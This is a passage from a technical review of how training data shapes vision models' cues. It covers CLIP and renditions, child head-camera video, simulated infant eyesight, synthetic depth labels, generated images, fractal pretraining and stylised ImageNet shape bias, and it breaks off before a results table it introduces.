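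Fang and colleagues didn't identify which images matter. CLIP may cope with sketches because its training data contain sketches. An earlier study removed training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar renditions among the pictures that remained. CLIP could have learned what sketches look like from these, so the earlier result doesn't rule out this explanation.

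To remove renditions altogether, they labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers so that about 98% of the accepted pictures were classified correctly, which meant rejecting many unclear ones. From about 200 million pictures, the classifiers selected 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures. The scores below are averages over several tests, from which they had removed pictures of the wrong kind.

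| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The second row is the best evidence that the lack of renditions caused the drop, because the second set differs from the first only in having renditions in place of some photographs. The random sample also contains collages, text and other unclear pictures that the first set lacks. The effect was about the same size in training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so the researchers expect it to hold for larger ones.

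CLIP needs to train on renditions to recognise them well, but removing them from its training data did not reduce its effective robustness on photographs, including ObjectNet's photographs of objects from odd viewpoints. So something in the training photographs themselves helps CLIP with odd viewpoints. Web photographs may show objects from more angles than ImageNet does. A direct test would be to remove LAION's photographs with unusual viewpoints and train CLIP again.

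The experiment also does not show what the model learned from the renditions. The researchers sorted pictures mainly by texture, counting those with fine surface detail as photographs and those with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions. A drawing of a cow keeps the outline but loses the hair, so adding drawings makes texture less predictive and could have shifted the model towards shape. Or the model may have learned separately what drawn cows look like, while still recognising photographed cows by their coats. A cue-conflict or suppression test on the first two models in the table would help decide between these explanations. Another test would be to train a model on photographs of everything, plus drawings of animals only, and then show it drawings of vehicles. If it recognised them well, it would have learned something general about drawings.

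### What a child's head camera teaches

First-person video removes most of the photographer's choices. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) used SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 31 months. Each child wore the camera for an hour or two a week. At five frames a second, the recordings gave about 9 million images, though neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

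The researchers trained networks on these frames without labels, mainly with DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2. They then froze each network and tested its features on nine tasks, most of them by training a simple classifier. The table shows each network's average score as a share of what the same kind of network scored when trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training images | Relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
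| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| One child, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6% |

Training on all three children's recordings gave hardly better results than training on one child's. Differences of a few points mean little, since the standard errors are around 7 points. The comparison also favours ImageNet, because only one of the nine tasks used pictures from a child's camera and several used web photographs.

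The study tested sensitivity to the background but did not measure shape bias. It used the CORe50 dataset, which shows 50 objects, each filmed against the same 11 backgrounds. The researchers trained a classifier on six of the backgrounds and tested it on the other five. The background gives no information about the object's identity, so a model that responded mainly to the background would score close to the 2% expected from guessing. Networks trained on a child's recordings did worse than the ImageNet network. Their attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that most influenced the features, also covered more of the background and followed low-level detail such as contours.

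A house offers few chances to separate objects from their surroundings. If a high chair is always in the same kitchen, training does little to make a network represent the two separately. Orhan and Lake suggest that learning to ignore the background may require seeing objects against many different ones. They found that networks trained on a tenth or a hundredth of ImageNet were also more sensitive to the background than the network trained on all of it, which supports this idea. This sensitivity may therefore come from a lack of variety, which a small set of web photographs shares, rather than from the first-person view.

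The evidence about shape and texture is only suggestive. The pictures whose features in the network were closest to those of a thatched roof showed rolls of hay, which have a similar surface. Separately, a picture generator trained on one child's video could complete half-hidden objects with roughly the right outline, texture and colour, but not with fine detail such as a dog's legs. The nine tasks included silhouettes and stylised pictures, but the study averaged the results for these with those for 15 other kinds of altered picture, so the average can't show whether the networks preferred shape. A cue-conflict test with a classifier trained on the frozen features would show whether they did.

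### Imitating an infant's eyesight

A camera worn by a child records what is in front of the child, but much more sharply than a newborn sees it. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) instead altered ordinary web photographs to imitate eyesight from birth to age 25, using published measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision. The simulated age rose during training, so the pictures became clearer.

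They imitated poor acuity with Gaussian blur. For a picture *w* pixels wide and an acuity of *x*, where normal adult vision is 1, the standard deviation of the blur is

*σ* = 4 × (20/600) × *w* / (100*x*).

Simulating an acuity of 20/600 takes a blur of 9 pixels on a picture 224 pixels wide. For normal adult acuity, the blur is 0.3 pixels, which is barely visible.

For contrast sensitivity, they split each picture into light-dark waves and deleted the weak ones. At age *t* in months, the program deletes every wave whose power is below

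*T* = *P* × *β* × (1 − *C*) / max(*t*/*λ*, 1),

where *P* is the power of the strongest wave, *C* is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* and *λ* are constants that the researchers chose. Suppose *β* is 0.0001 and *λ* is 100. At birth, if *C* is 0, the program deletes waves with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. At 200 months, if *C* is 0.9, the threshold is 20 times lower. For colour, they mixed each picture with a grey copy, starting with only the grey copy and gradually adding colour.

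The simulated age could rise by one, two or four months with each pass through the training pictures, which made the blurred period long, medium or short. The researchers tried 48 combinations of this rate and the two constants, and chose three for further tests. The table gives results for ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday classes. Shape bias was measured on the original cue-conflict images.

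| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures | 34% | 63.0% |
| Four months per pass | 70% | 65.0% |
| Two months per pass | 83% | About 58.7% |
| One month per pass | 90% | Not given |

The fastest schedule doubled shape bias and slightly improved accuracy. Shape bias also rose in the eight other architectures tested, including two vision transformers. Jaini and colleagues had already measured a shape bias of 99% for the image generator Imagen, although the paper describes its own best result as the strongest reliance on shape reported so far. Lu and colleagues usually give the median of the 16 classes' scores, not one score for all the images, so their figures aren't fully comparable with others.

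A network can reach a high shape bias by getting worse at texture, so a second test is useful. IllusionBench hides the outline of an object, such as a cat, in the arrangement of a scene, such as a forest. The network trained at one month per pass (this time on ImageNet) named the hidden shape in 36.2% of pictures, compared with 8.7% for the normal ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures reached only 14.3%, although such training also raises shape bias. The fastest schedule reached 16.4%, slightly below a CLIP model's 16.7%. So this schedule, which doesn't reduce accuracy, changes the answers to conflict images much more than it improves the recognition of hidden shapes.

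### Blur or contrast

Earlier researchers concentrated on blur. In 2021, Jang and Tong trained CNNs on pictures that went from blurry to clear, and in 2024 they studied CNNs made robust to blur. According to Lu and colleagues, such experiments used one or a few fixed levels of blur and made networks more robust, but left their shape bias far below people's.

Lu and colleagues tested which of their schedule's three components mattered by training networks with every combination of them, using the medium speed.

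| Components that develop | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast sensitivity had by far the largest effect. According to Lu and colleagues, this is because strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry texture, even at low frequencies. Blur removes fine detail regardless of its strength, but keeps weak, coarse texture that the contrast threshold would delete.

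The gain from acuity is uncertain. Each row comes from a single training run. In another analysis, where the paper averages the scores, the normal network's shape bias is about 43%, which is higher than the 41% for acuity alone. The normal network's training included some random blur, which might have hidden part of the effect, but leaving it out gave similar results.

These results don't establish that contrast always matters more than blur. As in the dispute over suppression, the researchers didn't check that the two alterations removed similar amounts of information. In most photographs the fine waves are also the weak ones, so the contrast threshold removes a lot of fine detail too. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so its alteration lasts for more of the training. The search over 48 combinations adjusted two constants that affect only contrast, while the amount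 of blur at each age came directly from human measurements. Two other ways of imitating contrast sensitivity gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on deleting waves abruptly. A fairer comparison would give blur the same tuning and match the two alterations by how much they reduce a fixed classifier's accuracy.

### Separating content, order and quality

Comparisons between a child's visual experience and a web dataset often mix differences in content (what the pictures show), quality (how clearly they show it), and order (when each picture or level of clarity appears in training).

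| Comparison | Content | Quality | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and head-camera video | Differs | Differs | Not tested |
| Normal and developmental training | Same | Differs | Differs |
| Developmental training, in order and shuffled | Same | Same mixture | Differs |

Orhan and Lake's recordings differ from ImageNet in image quality as well as content. The frames have low resolution and often contain motion blur, so the results can't show that the rooms and objects caused the sensitivity to the background. Training the network again on ImageNet photographs with the same resolution and motion blur would measure how much image quality contributed.

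Lu and colleagues tested whether order matters by shuffling the levels of acuity, contrast and colour over the course of training. This kept the same range of alterations but removed the progression from poor vision to good. The network trained this way developed a lower shape bias than the one trained in the normal order, and the gap was clear after the first 20 simulated months. Order therefore matters in this schedule, but the comparison doesn't show that development has to be gradual, because shuffling also mixes poor pictures into the final stage of training. A schedule that switched once from poor pictures to clear ones would test whether the gradual change adds anything.

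The order of content is a separate question, since a crawling baby and a walking toddler see different things. Lu and colleagues cite research in which the order of infant video mattered, and suggest combining such video with their alterations. A full experiment could train eight networks, one for each combination of web or head-camera pictures, normal or infant-like quality, and developmental or shuffled order. For the networks trained on normal-quality pictures, developmental order would mean the child's age when the video was recorded. Web photographs have no such order, so the researcher would have to create one, for example by starting with the kinds of object in the youngest child's video. All eight training sets should contain the same number of distinct scenes, because otherwise a lack of variety could again be mistaken for an effect of the first-person view.

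## Judging what synthetic images teach a model

Synthetic images let researchers choose the training distribution, which is largely a matter of chance with web photographs and head-camera video. How much control they have depends on the method. A graphics program renders exactly the scene its user describes, while an image generator follows a written prompt only loosely. Researchers also train networks on procedural patterns, such as fractals and structured noise, which come from a formula and depict nothing.

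| Kind | What it gets right | What it gets wrong or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | Exact distances, with matching occlusion and perspective | Colours are too clean, layouts too tidy, and the same few scenes recur |
| Generated pictures | A very wide range of subjects, styles and settings | Details can be wrong, camera noise and blur are rare, and there are no true distances |
| Procedural patterns | Some statistical properties of photographs, such as similar structure at different scales | Objects and scenes |

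### Why measured depth was a problem

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Anything V2*, replaced all the measured depth labels used to train the first version of their model with labels from rendered scenes. The faults in measured labels depend on how they are collected. Depth sensors misread glass and other transparent objects. Matching two side-by-side views fails on blank walls and repeating patterns, because many points look alike. Reconstruction from several photographs fails when something moves between them. Measured labels are also often too coarse to record chair legs, gaps between leaves or the exact edge of an object. Rendered scenes have correct labels even for a glass vase or a wire mesh.

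A network that learns from faulty labels tends to repeat the faults. In a 2024 challenge on transparent surfaces, 25.9% of MiDaS's estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, compared with 53.5% for the first Depth Anything and 83.6% for V2. None of the three had trained on the challenge's images. V2 also learned from a larger model than the first version did, so better labels may not explain the whole gain.

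DIML, a collection of real photographs with depth labels, gives a cleaner comparison. Yang and colleagues trained one model on its original labels and another on labels from their own network, which had learned depth from rendered scenes. They tested both on DA-2K, a set of about 1,000 pictures in which the model must pick the closer of two marked points. The first model scored 80.2% and the second 89.7%. Both trained on the same photographs, so the difference came from the labels. But correcting mistakes may not explain the whole gain, because the new labels also pass on what a very large network has learned about scenes in general.

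### How unlabelled photographs closed the gap

Rendered scenes have a different weakness. They cover too little of the world, because designers build a limited number of rooms and streets and the program takes many pictures of each. Yang and colleagues trained depth models on rendered scenes alone, starting from four families of pretrained encoder. Only the largest DINOv2 encoder gave good results on photographs, and even that model misjudged the depth of clouds and people's heads, because the scenes contained few people and little variety of sky.

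A model can do better when trained on synthetic images of different scenes than on a rendered copy of the test scenes. Virtual KITTI 2 imitates the streets in KITTI, but a model trained only on it scored 89.6% on the real KITTI pictures, while one trained only on Hypersim, a dataset of rendered rooms, scored 92.8%. Hypersim has three times as many images and probably a wider range of objects and surfaces, and either difference could outweigh the mismatch between rooms and streets.

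The solution had three steps:

1. Train a teacher, built on the largest DINOv2 (1.3 billion parameters), on 595,000 synthetic images with exact depth.
2. Have the teacher estimate depth for 62 million unlabelled photographs.
3. Train smaller students on those photographs, with the teacher's estimates as labels. In each picture, training ignores the 10% of the area where student and label disagree most, since the label may be wrong there.

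To find out what each kind of image contributed, Yang and colleagues trained students on the synthetic images, on the photographs, and on both. The table gives the students' accuracy on DA-2K, where the teacher scored 97.4%.

| Student | Synthetic images only | Both | Photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.8% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| Base | 92.9% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Large | 96.0% | 97.3% | 97.1% |

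Photographs helped the small student most, cutting its error rate from 10.2% to 4.7%. Once the students had photographs, the synthetic images barely changed the large student's score and slightly lowered the scores of the other two.

The students trained on photographs also saw about a hundred times as many pictures and learned from a stronger model's answers. Either difference could have raised their scores even with rendered pictures. Another experiment suggests that the photographs themselves mattered. When the researchers added any one of eight collections of photographs to the small student's synthetic images, its average relative error fell on KITTI, NYUv2 and ETH3D, which all show real scenes, but rose on Sintel, which comes from an animated film. Extra pictures and a good teacher alone should have lowered the error on Sintel too. Adding all eight collections together did lower it,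 so variety probably helps as well.

The teacher learned depth only from synthetic images, but its training also depended on real ones. It was built on DINOv2, which had already learned from 142 million photographs. About a fifth of the synthetic images came from BlendedMVS, a dataset made from 3D reconstructions of real scenes.

Comparing encoders shows how much this earlier training can matter. When Yang and colleagues trained SynCLR, which had learned entirely from generated pictures, on synthetic depth data, it scored 46.9% on NYUv2. A DINOv2 of similar size scored 97.6%. The generated pictures may not be the main reason for the gap, because the two encoders also had different training methods, and SAM, which had learned to outline objects in real photographs, scored only 74.5%.

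These scores measure accuracy, and V2's high scores on the DepthCues probes measure how well cues can be decoded from the model, so neither identifies the cues it learned to use from rendered scenes. Researchers could easily study this with a renderer. They could train two copies of a network on the same streets, one with a level camera and one with a camera that tilts at random, then give both the tilt test that van Dijk and de Croon used. If training with tilt removed the error, the level camera would be its likely cause.

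### What later depth estimators do

Recent models mostly keep exact synthetic labels and use real images to supply variety. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, trained their teacher on 20 synthetic datasets, compared with five for V2, and report that the larger collection clearly improved its estimates. They also found a use for noisy measured depth. The teacher gives only relative depth, so they fit it to the measurements by choosing the scale *s* and shift *t* that minimise

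Σₚ (*s d̃*ₚ + *t* − *d*ₚ)²,

where *d̃*ₚ is the teacher's value at point *p*, *d*ₚ is the measured distance, and the sum leaves out points that fit badly. Suppose that the teacher gives 0.2 for a table measured at 3 m and 0.6 for a wall measured at 7 m. Then *s* is 10 and *t* is 1. A glass vase with a teacher value of 0.4 gets a distance of 5 m, even if the sensor looked straight through it and recorded the wall. The measurements therefore set the overall scale, while the teacher supplies the detail.

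Other researchers have also supplemented synthetic training images with real ones. *Depth Any Panoramas* (2025) describes a model that learned from 110,000 synthetic panoramas and then labelled real ones. A second network selected the most reliable labels for further training. *D³-Predictor* (2025) reports that increasing the synthetic training set to 75,000 images brought only marginal gains, which the paper attributes to a lack of variety. Its developers therefore added real images with estimated labels. The paper's explanation is compatible with the gains in *Depth Anything 3*, which came from adding many new sources. The gap between synthetic and real images also appears in surgical imaging. *Real-time Monocular 2D and 3D Perception of Endoluminal Scenes* (2026) describes a network for surgical endoscopes that did very well on rendered images but often made errors on clinical ones. Its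 developers then trained a student network on 25,000 real clinical images.

Some developers mix the sources from the start. *EfficientDepth* (2025) combines measured depth, depth from stereo photographs, synthetic scenes and estimated labels. The paper says that synthetic scenes teach fine detail, but that a model trained on them alone may generalise poorly. *DepthMaster* (2026) lists how often training draws on each dataset, which can differ greatly from the dataset's share of the images. Waymo, a set of real driving scenes, has 788,000 frames and a weight of 5%. Structured3D, a set of rendered rooms, has 35,000 frames and a weight of 20%, so each of its frames appears about 90 times as often in training as a Waymo frame.

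In *PXDepth*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a depth estimator on 13 synthetic datasets and no photographs. However, its encoder starts with the weights of an earlier depth estimator, MoGe-2, so it inherits whatever MoGe-2 learned from its own training data. According to a recent survey, *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), synthetic datasets still often lack the realism and diversity of real ones.

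### Whether rendered objects need to be realistic

The image-to-3D models in *Cue3D* did much worse on meaningless assembled shapes than on everyday objects. In *LRM-Zero*, Xie, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model can instead learn from such shapes and then reconstruct everyday objects.

Xie and colleagues' program builds each shape from one to nine cubes, spheres, cylinders, cones and rings. It stretches, turns and places them at random, then covers them with random textures. It also gives some shapes uneven, curved surfaces, cuts hollows into some, and reduces parts of some to thin wire frames. Xie and colleagues trained a reconstruction model on 400,000 of these shapes and compared it with the same kind of model trained on Objaverse, a large collection of 3D models, mostly of recognisable things.

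Both models received eight pictures of an object, with the camera positions, and had to predict how it looked from other directions. The score, PSNR, is 10 log₁₀(1/*E*), where *E* is the mean squared error of pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On scanned household objects, the Objaverse model scored 33.2 and the assembled-shape model 31.6, or typical pixel errors of about 2.2% and 2.6%. On a set of Amazon products, the errors were about 2.8% and 3.7%. The assembled-shape model was therefore nearly as accurate, although it had trained on no recognisable objects.

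The local geometry of the training shapes affected what the model could reconstruct. Removing the cut-outs lowered the score on household objects from 30.8 to 29.8 in a lower-resolution version of the experiment, and the model failed on some hollow objects. Removing the wire frames hardly changed the score, but the model failed to reconstruct thin parts such as chair and table legs. Thin parts cover few pixels, so an average over all pixels can hide these failures.

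Xie and colleagues also tested both models on new assembled shapes. The model trained on such shapes scored 28.2, and the Objaverse model scored 26.5. This supports the suggestion that the image-to-3D models struggled with assembled shapes partly because the shapes were unfamiliar, not only because they had no meaning.

But a model given eight pictures and known camera positions can find the same patch of surface in several views and calculate its position by geometry, so it has much less need than a model given one picture to infer solid shape from an outline or shading. The uniform lighting in the training pictures also left little directional shading to learn from. Xie and colleagues suggest that their model falls behind mainly on surfaces that none of the eight pictures shows, where it has to rely on what objects usually look like. They also say that assembled shapes are poorly suited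 to training a model that works from one picture. To test this, researchers could train a single-image model on each collection and measure its error separately on visible and hidden surfaces.

### Networks trained on generated pictures

In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested which visual cues networks trained on generated images rely on. One ResNet-50 learned from images whose prompts combined a class name, a broader term and a randomly chosen place, as in "goldfish, fish inside kitchen". A vision transformer (ViT-B) learned from images generated from class names alone. SynCLR learned from images whose prompts came from a language model.

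The table compares them with networks trained on photographs. The background gap is the measure from Xiao and colleagues' cut-and-paste test. The last column gives the average share of accuracy that remains after ten kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Background gap | Accuracy kept after damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 5.7 points | 66% |
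| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 8.5 points | 34% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8% | 7.9 points | 70% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 5.4 points | 50% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million real | 84.5% | 6.0 points | 84% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 6.2 points | 62% |

SynCLR comes close to DINOv2 in accuracy and background gap. However, the researchers trained a final classifier on real ImageNet photographs for both models, so SynCLR's results don't come from training on generated images alone.

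The ResNet-50 result is surprising because prompts with random places should have broken the link between objects and backgrounds. The network trained on those pictures lost 8.5 of its 44.4 points when the background changed class, nearly a fifth, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost about a fifteenth. For many prompts, the generator may have drawn the object in its usual surroundings instead of the place named. Researchers could check this by labelling the backgrounds in a sample of the pictures. The network may also have relied more on the background because it was poor at recognising objects.

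For a fairer comparison, Singh and colleagues ran the same cue tests on CLIP models from Fan, Chen and colleagues' *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training* (2023), which were trained on real pictures, generated pictures or a mixture. Damage here means only changes applied without regard to the scene's depth, such as noise and blur.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias | Background gap | Accuracy kept after damage |
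|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million real | 55% | 51% | 7.3 points | 44% |
| 371 million generated | 55% | 58% | 5.3 points | 31% |
| 371 million real | 66% | 52% | 7.2 points | 52% |
| 371 million, real and generated | 66% | 60% | 5.6 points | 52% |

The models in the first two rows are equally accurate, but reaching that accuracy took nearly six times as many generated pictures as real ones. The generated pictures gave a somewhat higher shape bias and a smaller background gap, but much less resistance to damage. Since accuracy was equal, these differences aren't just side effects of a weaker model. The background gap needs some caution, because for real pictures it was 5.7 points at 256 million and over 7 at the other sizes, with no steady trend.

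Singh and colleagues argue that networks trained on generated pictures handle damaged images poorly because generated pictures are clean. Real photographs contain noise and blur, so training on them exposes a network to some damage. Replacing some of the generated pictures with real ones raised the share of accuracy kept on damaged images from 31% to 52%, which fits this explanation. But real photographs also differ from generated ones in other ways, so a direct test would be to train a network on generated pictures with realistic camera noise and blur added.

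Adding more generated pictures brought diminishing returns. A ViT-B trained on pictures generated from class names reached 44% accuracy with a million pictures, 49% with 4 million and 51% with 16 million. An ordinary ViT-B trained on 1.2 million photographs reached 77%.

Geng and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024). A generator learns from existing pictures, so researchers could search those pictures for suitable examples and train on them instead. Geng and colleagues compared the two approaches and concluded that the retrieved real images were the better training set. A gain from generated pictures is therefore weak evidence for generation unless it exceeds the gain from retrieval. Generation may still be useful for combinations that are rare in the original collection, such as cows on sand, if the generator can draw them accurately.

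### Whether generated pictures are poor in texture

Singh and colleagues suggest that the shape bias is higher because generated pictures vary in shape but may lack variety in texture. They did not test this, and the argument is incomplete. If every generated cow had the same coat, that coat would be an excellent cue to "cow", and a network would be more likely to use texture. A lack of variety would favour shape only if different classes shared the same textures, for example if the generator gave cows and camels the same smooth fur.

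The effect of the prompts is also evidence against explaining the results by the generator alone. Singh and colleagues compared ViT-B models trained on pictures from three kinds of prompt, keeping the classes and the number of pictures the same.

| Prompt | Shape bias, 1 million pictures | Shape bias, 16 million pictures | ImageNet accuracy, 16 million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name and a caption | 33% | 45% | 60% |
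| Class name | 39% | 56% | 51% |
| CLIP's 80 templates | 57% | 69% | 55% |

With 16 million pictures, the choice of prompt changed shape bias by 24 points, while the choice between real and generated pictures changed CLIP's shape bias by only 6. Some of CLIP's templates specify a drawing, a sketch or a cartoon. Such pictures may make texture less predictive, as renditions in web collections may. Shape bias also rose by 12 to 17 points for every kind of prompt when the number of pictures increased from 1 million to 16 million.

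The generator's shape bias doesn't seem to carry over fully to its pictures. Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 93% when they used Stable Diffusion itself as a classifier, far higher than that of any of the models trained on its pictures.

The textures in cue-conflict images also come from real photographs, and a network trained only on generated images may fail to recognise them. Its shape bias would then be high even if it were no better at recognising shape. Singh and colleagues don't report the shape and texture accuracies behind the score, so their results can't rule this out.

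One could test the texture explanation by training two BagNets, which see only small patches of a picture, one on real pictures and the other on generated ones. Each would then classify new pictures of the type it was trained on. If the textures in generated pictures are a poor guide to class, the accuracy gap between a BagNet and an ordinary network trained on the same pictures should be larger for generated pictures than for real ones.

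### Fractals and noise

Some synthetic images contain no objects at all. A fractal repeats similar structure at different scales, as ferns and snowflakes do. A common way to draw one is to start from a point and repeatedly apply a formula chosen at random from a small set, each of the form

**x**′ = *A***x** + **b**,

where the matrix *A* shrinks and turns the picture and the vector **b** shifts it. The points that this produces build up a pattern. A different set of matrices and vectors gives a different pattern, so the set can serve as a class label and nobody has to label anything by hand.

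In *Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021), Kataoka and colleagues trained networks on fractals before training them further on real tasks. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad and colleagues, 2021) compared fractals with statistical patterns and with images from untrained generators. *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets* (Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2023) reports that some networks from this line of work did better than networks first trained on ImageNet. Baradad and colleagues concluded that synthetic images need to be diverse and share structural properties with photographs, but need not look realistic. One such property is sparsity, meaning that most small regions are nearly uniform and only a few contain strong edges. Another is having edges with a clear direction.

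Benarous and colleagues then tested whether shape bias predicts which synthetic images are good for training. They used six sets of 95,000 small images. One contained fractals, and four came from untrained versions of the image generator StyleGAN, with random settings or with adjustments that added fine noise, sparsity or oriented edges. The sixth came from a StyleGAN trained on the output of 21,000 short graphics programs. They trained two ResNets and a vision transformer on each set, froze the features, and trained new final layers on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small real photographs.

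Training on images from the untrained generator with random settings produced the highest shape bias, but not especially high accuracy on photographs. The set based on graphics programs, which was probably the most diverse, gave the best accuracy. Benarous and colleagues suggest that the random images produce a high shape bias because they are smooth and contain little texture. A network can therefore rely on shape because its training images lacked fine detail, without having learned much that helps it recognize real objects.

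Their measure of shape bias differs from the usual one. They classify each cue-conflict image by its five nearest neighbours among the other images' features, first by shape and then by texture. But the 1,200 images come from only 160 object photographs and 48 texture photographs. On average, about 6 other images share an image's object photograph, and 24 share its texture photograph. A network could match images by detecting a shared source photograph, without recognising the class of either cue, and it has more chances to do so for texture. This could distort the absolute scores, though it affects all six datasets.

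Architecture and training method also changed the result. During training on Tiny ImageNet, shape bias rose in every group except ResNets trained without labels. It fell during training on the synthetic sets, even for a transformer whose shape bias had risen on photographs under the same kind of training. The study used six datasets and small images, so its results don't establish how shape bias relates to accuracy in general, but they include clear counterexamples to the idea that a higher shape bias means better training data.

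### Comparing synthetic and real sets fairly

Most of these comparisons change more than the source of the images.

| Comparison | What was the same | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Original and new depth labels on DIML | Photographs | Nothing obvious |
| Assembled shapes and Objaverse | Type of network, roughly the number of objects | One training setting, which Xie and colleagues changed to keep training stable |
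| CLIP on 371 million real or generated pictures | Number of pictures | How well the captions fit the pictures |
| ViT-B on real or generated pictures | Classes | Number of pictures (1.2 million and 16 million) |

A fairer experiment could start with 1,000 photographs from each of 100 classes. A language model with vision would describe each photograph, and an image generator would make one picture from each description. The two sets would have the same size and classes, and roughly the same mixture of objects and settings. A third set, retrieved from the generator's training data with the same descriptions, would show whether generation adds anything. For rendered scenes, the researcher should match the number of distinct scenes as well as the number of images, because a thousand views of one room offer little variety.

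Researchers need to check the labels in every set. A prompt for "crane" may produce a bird when the class is the machine, and some web photographs have wrong labels too. If people find errors in 10% of the generated pictures and 2% of the photographs, researchers should correct both sets or make the error rates equal, because otherwise the comparison partly measures label quality.

All sets need the same augmentation, but it may not affect them equally. Blur and noise change a clean generated picture more than a photograph that already has both. The researcher should therefore train on each set with only crops and mirror images, then repeat the training with blur and noise. If the gap in resistance to image damage closes, it arose mainly because the generated pictures lacked camera faults. All networks should start from random weights, and any final classifier should train on the same kind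 of images as the rest of its network. Otherwise, photographs could enter the synthetic condition unnoticed.

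## Checking whether a change of cue makes a model more reliable

Retraining can change which cue a model uses without making the model more accurate where people need it to be. It can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the cue. Researchers have examined this most closely for shape bias, because early results suggested that networks that rely on shape are also more accurate on images with noise, blur or bad weather.

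### Training on stylised images

That suggestion came from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. The researchers created Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The painting's brushwork replaced the original textures but left most outlines recognisable. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the cue-conflict images, so a network couldn't do well on the test just by learning one method's artefacts.

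Texture is a poor cue in stylised pictures. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels put the right label in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of stylised ones, even after training on them. A ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0%.

Training ResNet-50 only on stylised pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also handled most of the distortions in the researchers' own tests better than an ordinary ResNet-50, although it had not been trained on them. The researchers argued that noise and rain easily disrupt texture but leave shape fairly stable.

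Their other results don't fit this explanation well. The last column below gives the error score (lower is better) on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. Kim and colleagues measured the shape biases in the last two rows.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 22% | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised pictures | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 |
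| Both | 37% | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs | 23% | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network with the highest shape bias was no more robust on ImageNet-C than the ordinary one. It did better on noise but worse on three of the four kinds of blur. The small gain in ordinary accuracy, from 76.1% to 76.7%, came from a network whose shape bias had fallen almost back to its starting point, so a preference for shape can't explain it. The gain might come from a better ability to recognise shapes, since that network's shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS is 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network.

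*Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (Brochu, 2019) applied the same method to four smaller tasks, starting from networks already trained on ImageNet. The table compares a ResNet-34 trained on each task's photographs with one trained on the photographs and stylised copies. For dog breeds and foods, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five predictions.

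| Task | Photographs: ordinary training | Photographs: with stylised copies | Stylised test: ordinary training | Stylised test: with stylised copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kinds of dice | 99.94% | 99.97% | 50.65% | 99.76% |
| Dogs and cats | 99.15% | 99.07% | 87.42% | 96.44% |
| 120 dog breeds | 94.58% | 92.63% | 34.52% | 75.70% |
| 101 foods | 92.90% | 89.73% | 18.16% | 73.31% |

Brochu concludes that the method increases shape bias and robustness but doesn't clearly improve accuracy. The evidence for robustness is narrow, because the test pictures had the same kind of alteration as the training pictures. Brochu also inferred shape bias from those scores and didn't run a cue-conflict test. The loss on foods makes sense, since colour and surface help distinguish dishes.

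### Separating stylisation from shape bias

Training on stylised images makes texture less useful, but it also shows the network much more varied pictures. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects by also training on edge drawings, which keep outlines and remove texture without adding style.

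The experiment used 20 ImageNet classes and a small ResNet. Each network trained first on one kind of altered picture, then on a mix of altered pictures and ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs. The table shows how they classified 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those classifications, and their average accuracy on photographs with ImageNet-C types of damage.

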